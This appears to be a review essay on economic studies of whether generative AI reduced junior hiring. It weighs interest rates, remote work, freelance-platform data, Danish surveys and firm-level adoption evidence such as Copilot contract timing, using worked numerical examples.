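Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the downturn started too early for generative AI to have caused it. They analysed more than 238 million US job postings and found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

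They also point out that a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers when employment is measured in narrow age bands. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and it hires and dismisses nobody for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because its oldest members turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size as younger colleagues age into them. Consistent with a general hiring slowdown, postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

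In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from unemployment insurance records. The risk of claiming benefits in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. They too find a large effect of exposure after the release, but it is no longer significant once they let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates.

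Unemployment claims are a poor test of the payroll result because graduates who have never been hired usually can't claim. To study graduates, Frank and colleagues used about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were under-represented in the jobs most exposed to AI compared with earlier classes at the same stage, and the gap appeared before ChatGPT was released. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a weak market for graduates in general.

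In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied to the interest-rate argument in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They pointed out that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the 18-point gap almost unchanged. But the sensitivity measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effects of technology firms losing cheap funding.

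The economists have a better answer to the ageing argument. They find a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds. This matters because exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people enter them later and a hiring freeze would affect 22- to 25-year-olds more.

With controls for each firm, the decline became significant only in 2024, and the researchers accept that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier drop. The August 2026 version adds a longer history. Relative to the least exposed fifth, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, and by November 2022 the gap was back near its old level. The other 17 points came later, and the decline continued well after interest rates had peaked.

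I think the objection succeeds against November 2022 as a starting date and against blaming AI for most of what happened in the following year. It is weaker against the continued widening since 2024. But the evidence that the decline began in 2024 comes from the calculation with firm controls, the one that has since become less stable.

The same objection applies to the UK study, since the Bank of England had been raising rates for almost a year before ChatGPT's release. But the American dates may not apply to Britain. If British hiring in exposed jobs had started falling as early as American postings did, Klein Teeselink's check for parallel trends should have shown at least some of the decline, though that check goes back only to 2021.

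An anonymous commenter on the website of the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank that published Iscenko and Curto Millet's essay, claims to have helped with the UK paper. The commenter says there was less hiring for exposed jobs even within the same firm, so interest rates can't be the explanation. Even if that description is right, it doesn't rule out interest rates, because a firm facing higher borrowing costs might cancel a software project and keep its warehouse running.

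Remote work is a bigger threat to the UK result. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. AI exposure and suitability for remote work each predict a fall in the junior share of hires when analysed separately. When both are included in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often undetectable.

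Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression as Lambert and Schindler on ADP records and got the opposite result. The AI effect grew, and remote work no longer predicted a decline. The difference must come from the data, including how each team defines junior workers. Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and seniority, as Klein Teeselink does, while the payroll study uses age, so the American rebuttal supports Klein Teeselink's study less than it supports the payroll study.

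### Freelance platforms

On sites such as Upwork, clients hire people for a single article, translation or piece of code. Many contracts last days or weeks, so a client who finds a chatbot good enough can stop hiring almost immediately. If AI replaces such work, demand should drop within months of a chatbot's release. Interest rates rose over more than a year, and remote work had spread well before, so neither would naturally cause a sudden drop in writing jobs just after November 2022.

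In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu compared freelance postings for work that is easy to automate, such as writing and programming, with postings for work that depends more on manual skills. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for the easily automated work had fallen 21 percent relative to postings for the more manual work. Postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell 17 percent after image generators arrived.

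The second result is especially useful in the dispute over timing because the main image generators came out in 2022, before ChatGPT, and threatened different freelancers. A general slowdown could produce the same pattern only if it hit designers after the image generators were released and writers after ChatGPT was.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers' earnings on Upwork in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the affected writing occupations got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month than those in less affected occupations, and earned 5.2 percent less. That implies about 3 percent less income per job (0.948 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.967). Pay should react faster on Upwork than in payroll data because freelancers renegotiate their price with every contract, whereas employers rarely cut an existing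 salary.

The 2 percent figure is not directly comparable with the much larger 21 percent fall in postings, because it comes from tracking individual freelancers rather than counting adverts, and the two studies use different comparison groups. Hui and his co-authors found no sign that a strong record protected freelancers, and some evidence that top freelancers lost more. This counts against the idea that experience shields people from AI, though experience on a platform may mean good reviews for well-defined tasks rather than the judgment a senior employee develops inside a firm.

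Ole Teutloff and co-authors sorted job postings into 116 skill groups in *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025), and labelled each group as substitutable by language models, complementary to them or unaffected. Demand for substitutable skills such as writing and translation fell 20 to 50 percent below its expected trend, most sharply for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming grew 24 percent, and demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled. Even within the complementary groups, demand for novices generally fell. A single exposure score would hide much of this variation, because a translator and a chatbot developer can both score high.

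More recent evidence comes from the clients' spending. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), by Stevens of the US payments company Ramp, tracked firms' spending up to late 2025. Among the firms that had relied most on freelance marketplaces, each one-dollar drop in spending there was associated with an increase of about three cents in spending on AI providers. This is consistent with firms replacing freelancers with AI at a much lower cost, but some of those firms may have stopped needing the work.

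None of these percentages can be applied to employees. A freelancer often sells one self-contained task with clear instructions and a finished product, while an employee does many tasks, knows the firm and its customers, and can take on other work when AI handles part of the job. Dismissing an employee also costs far more than not advertising another freelance job. Some of the lost freelance work may have moved to employees. For example, a marketing assistant who now drafts product descriptions with a chatbot no longer needs to hire a copywriter, which may make her job safer.

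## Firms and workers known to use AI

Exposure studies, such as Klein Teeselink's in the UK and the American payroll study, cannot easily rule out interest rates as an explanation for their results. Researchers who know which employers use AI can compare two software companies, one that uses it and one that doesn't. Both companies face interest rates, so rates are a much weaker explanation for any difference between them.

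Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't raises a new difficulty, because firms choose whether to adopt it. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, show how misleading this comparison can be. They had licence records for GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 multinational firms that already stored and managed their code on GitHub. Before Copilot's business version came out in January 2023, the firms that later bought it were larger and had been hiring faster than the rest. Raymond and Dillon first compared buyers with non-buyers before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to non-buyers, the buyers' technical hiring fell 10.1 percent, and their technical headcount rose 6.7 percent.

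A researcher could present a change in either hiring or headcount as the effect of AI, even if AI had no effect. Suppose two firms start 2021 with 1,000 people each and nobody leaves. The first hires 100 people in 2021, 60 in 2022 and 20 in 2023, when it also buys a useless AI tool. The second hires 20 every year. In 2023, the first firm's hiring is 75 percent below its 2021–22 average, while the second firm's is unchanged. Yet the first firm's year-end headcount is 4.4 percent above its 2021–22 average, compared with 2.9 percent for the second. The tool appears to both cut hiring and raise employment because the first firm hired heavily before buying it.

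### Danish chatbot users

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers whether they used AI. With Denmark's national statistics office, they surveyed people in 11 occupations in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and got about 25,000 usable responses each time. The occupations are teaching, journalism, accounting, software development, marketing, law, human resources, clerical work, financial advice, customer support and IT support. Each has at least one task that Eloundou and colleagues labelled E1. Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the responses to administrative records of everyone's monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

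Chatbot users whose employers encouraged use earned about 9 percent more than non-users at workplaces that did not encourage it, and users whose employers did not encourage it earned about 4 percent more than those same non-users. Both gaps existed in full before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Afterward, the earnings and hours of users and non-users moved together, and the margins of error exclude an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. The margins are wider for individual occupations, though none of the 11 shows a significant effect. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved over an hour a day, had no unusual change in earnings.

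The average time saving was small. In an earlier version of the same paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put it at 3 percent of working time, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. Most users (85 percent) said they spent at least some of the saved time on other tasks. An employer can't easily cut jobs when each worker saves only about an hour a week.

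Chatbots also created work. About 8 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks at employers with no chatbot policy, tool or training, and the share was roughly twice as high at employers with such initiatives. About 35 percent of the new AI-related work was checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Teachers, for example, now try to detect homework written by AI, and 10 percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of the technology.

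Users were also more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Chatbots may help people do jobs they lack the training for, but people who are new to a job may also ask a chatbot more often. People often change occupation for better pay anyway.

Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces, which bears more directly on hiring. About 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbot use. The study found no difference between those workplaces and others in how total hours changed, again to within 2 percent, or in how the share of early-career workers changed, to within a third of a percentage point.

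Denmark has lost early-career jobs too, including in software development, customer support and marketing. Across the exposed occupations, the early-career share fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8 percent. If every workplace that encouraged chatbots had the largest fall the margin of error allows, the overall share would drop by 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points, which is less than a quarter of the actual decline.

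This is a serious problem for the view that exposed occupations declined because AI is doing the work of juniors. It is a smaller problem for Klein Teeselink's other interpretation, that firms are holding back on hiring because they don't know what AI will be able to do. A firm that freezes recruitment while it decides whether to buy AI counts as a non-adopter, and Humlum and Vestergaard accept that such freezes may explain part of the pattern. Their comparison group also includes many AI users. Some 41 percent of workers at employers with no chatbot initiative had used a chatbot at work, compared with 93 percent where the employer encouraged use, provided a company chatbot and offered training.

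The paper's emphasis has changed more than its main result. The 2025 version ruled out effects above 1 percent, attributed the small effects to modest time savings that barely fed through to wages, and presented the findings as a challenge to predictions of imminent upheaval. The 2026 version rules out only effects above 2 percent, has a new title, and gives much more attention to new tasks and changes of occupation. It argues that firms are reorganising work before any effect appears in pay or hours. That is plausible, but two years of unchanged pay and hours can't show that a larger effect is coming.

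Executives in other countries also reported little effect. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three.

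### Early adopters in Denmark

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler of Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, reached a different conclusion in *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (September 2026). They used an official technology survey to identify firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They then followed those firms through a register of every wage payment in Denmark and compared them with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

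Adopters were larger to begin with, so the researchers compared each firm with its own projected path rather than comparing employment levels across firms. They based each projection on the firm's growth in 2021 and 2022. By late 2025, adopters had fallen about 11 percent further below their paths than non-adopters. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents (two half-time employees count as one), which were about 15 percent below. Larger adopters stayed on their paths.

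The small firms shrank relative to trend by hiring less, and wages were unaffected. Employment at adopters fell 25 percent below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7 percent below trend in other occupations, with a sharper fall among young graduates. Larger adopters moved staff from exposed occupations to less exposed ones without reducing total headcount.

The 11 percent shortfall depends heavily on the projected path. An imaginary firm with 50 employees that grew 8 percent a year in 2021 and 2022 and then slowed to 4 percent would have 56 employees after three years instead of the projected 63. That is a shortfall of 11 percent, even though the firm hired steadily. If small adopters had an unusually strong recovery from the pandemic, some of their measured shortfall may reflect the end of that recovery. Raymond and Dillon saw this sort of boom and slowdown among Copilot buyers.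 Such a slowdown would also make the gap widen steadily, as it did in Denmark.

A fading boom doesn't easily explain why the larger adopters stayed on trend, or why the shortfall was much greater in exposed occupations. Bonin and colleagues still do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. They think a firm's wider strategy probably determines both its use of AI and its hiring. For example, an owner who decides to run a leaner business might both buy AI tools and stop recruiting.

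Their results also suggest that an exposure study could greatly overstate AI's effect on employment. AI-exposed industries in Denmark did lose employment, but adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the pattern. The rest arose because those industries contain more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. An economist with only exposure scores could not have separated the two causes.

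### How both Danish results can hold

The two studies agree on pay, since neither found an effect. The results for individual workers also fit with a hiring slowdown, because Humlum and Vestergaard's survey covers only people who had jobs in the 11 occupations in 2024 and leaves out graduates whom nobody hired.

The results for employers are harder to reconcile. The central bank's adopters were already 6 percent below their paths after two years, well outside Humlum and Vestergaard's 2 percent margin, so the extra year of data can't fully explain the difference.

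Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies define an adopter. The central bank's adopters all started in 2023, when only 15 percent of surveyed firms used AI, and the comparison firms reported no use. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots in late 2024 with workplaces that didn't, where many people used them anyway. A workplace that began encouraging them that autumn counted as an adopter, even though it had almost no time to change its hiring.

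Firm size could also hide an effect. Suppose 20 small adopters with 50 employees each end up with 15 percent fewer employees than expected, while two large ones with 1,000 each match expectations. The average shortfall is nearly 14 percent per firm but only 5 percent of the jobs. Any study that gives large employers more weight will find a smaller effect, and the effect on national employment will be smaller still. Bonin and colleagues have so far detected no effect in the Danish economy as a whole.

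The benchmarks also differ. If a firm was growing faster than its non-adopting rivals and then slows to their rate after ChatGPT's release, it falls short of its own earlier path but does no worse than the rivals over that period. This difference may explain less than it seems to, because Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces with and without chatbot initiatives had been on similar paths beforehand.

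### Foreign affiliates in 41 countries

In a later study, *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) also looked at adopters, analysing 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They counted a company as an adopter if its job adverts involved the use of generative AI.

Companies that advertise for AI skills may already be growing, so the two economists compared the foreign affiliates of adopting companies with similar affiliates of other companies. If a German manufacturer takes up AI, its Brazilian subsidiary may get the technology for reasons that have little to do with business in Brazil. This removes much of the bias that arises because growing firms are more likely to adopt AI. The comparison would not isolate the effect of AI if parent companies that adopt it also reorganise their subsidiaries in other ways, for example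 by moving graduate recruitment to headquarters.

Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) gives the main estimates. The paper's abstract indicates how confident the economists are in each result.

| Outcome at adopters | Estimate | How firmly the abstract states it |
|---|---|---|
| Junior share of staff | −1.9 percentage points | As the main finding, without reservation |
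| Senior employment | +6.7% | As the main reason the junior share fell |
| Junior employment | −3% | As a lesser part of the change |
| Total employment | Modest growth | As "suggestive" |
| Productivity | Modest gain | As "suggestive", and dependent on an economic model |

A hypothetical affiliate with 290 juniors and 710 senior staff would have 281 juniors after a 3 percent fall and 758 senior staff after a 6.7 percent rise. The junior share would drop from 29 to 27.1 percent, and total employment would grow by about 4 percent. The overall effect depends on a firm's starting mix as well as on AI, so the same two percentage changes would have reduced total employment if juniors had made up more than about 69 percent of the staff.

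The rise in employment, which King's College London put in its headline, is one of the paper's less certain results. The shift from junior to senior staff is much better established, and it appeared in countries as different as Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UK. According to Business Standard, junior losses were somewhat deeper in richer and more digitised economies. This seems to conflict with Carey and Klein Teeselink's finding that job postings for exposed occupations fell less in countries with good digital infrastructure, but digital readiness may protect total hiring without protecting juniors.

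Job adverts are an imperfect record of which firms use AI. A law firm that gives every employee a chatbot may never mention it in an advert, and would then count as a non-adopter. Humlum and Vestergaard raise this doubt about US research by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, who also infer adoption from adverts. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that junior employment fell sharply at adopting firms relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. The fall came from slower hiring and was largest in exposed occupations. The junior share of staff therefore fell because firms had fewer juniors, whereas in the 41-country study it fell mostly because they had more senior staff.

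### Why employment can rise at adopters and fall at exposed firms

Klein Teeselink's UK study found 4.5 percent lower employment at highly exposed firms. This is compatible with growth at firms that adopt AI, because adopters can grow while exposed firms as a group shrink.

In a hypothetical example, ten highly exposed firms have 100 employees each. Three adopt AI, win customers from the others and grow to 104 employees each. The other seven lose business or postpone hiring, and shrink to 92 each. Together the ten firms now employ 956 people, so a study of exposure finds a 4.4 percent fall in employment if less exposed firms haven't changed. A study of adoption compares 104 with 92 and finds that adopters are 13 percent ahead. Both results are correct, but most of the adopters' lead comes from the decline at the other seven firms, so it doesn't show that the industry would grow if every firm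 adopted AI.

Companies with foreign affiliates tend to be large, and in Denmark the large firms that adopted AI kept their headcount while the small ones fell behind. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's result, even if right for multinationals, could therefore be wrong for a firm with 30 employees.

The UK and 41-country estimates for juniors are both negative, at −5.8 and −3 percent. They differ mainly on senior staff, who account for nearly all the growth at firms that adopted AI.

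### When contract dates decide who adopts

Raymond and Dillon used the dates of contract reviews to address the problem that firms choose whether to adopt Copilot. A large company's legal, security and purchasing staff all have to approve new software, and getting them together takes time. GitHub's business customers already bring these staff together for regular contract reviews, and the companies had set the dates before Copilot's launch. A firm with a review in February 2023 could therefore buy Copilot more easily that spring than a firm with a review in November, regardless of either firm's hiring plans.

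A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical staff a month. Since the review changed the decision of only about one firm in five, the effect on those firms must have been much larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that it reduced their technical hiring by 29 percent, to about 39 hires a quarter instead of 55.

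Departures did not rise, and technical headcount did not measurably change. The missing hires amount to about 0.2 percent of an average firm's workforce each quarter, too few to detect from total employment alone. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals. These results make it unlikely that reviews simply coincide with budget cuts.

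Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced engineers held steady. Experienced recruits also had about 1.3 more years of potential experience than before. This is the best causal evidence so far that AI use itself reduces junior hiring, though it covers only one tool, one kind of work and mostly large employers.

It also shows that AI can't explain all of the decline in technology hiring. At firms that never bought Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7 percent in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022 to the general downturn in those occupations.

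Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked 718 software teams' firms as they adopted coding assistants and, later, AI agents that carry out longer tasks on their own. Both made coding more productive, but output and employment changed less than those gains would imply. With agents, code took longer to review and more of it needed revision. If experienced engineers do most of the reviewing, faster coding makes their time scarcer and reduces the need for juniors to write routine code, which may help explain why experienced engineers have kept their value.

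Raymond and Dillon point out that junior workers large firms turn away may find jobs at smaller employers. In Denmark, however, the small firms that adopted AI were the ones that cut hiring.
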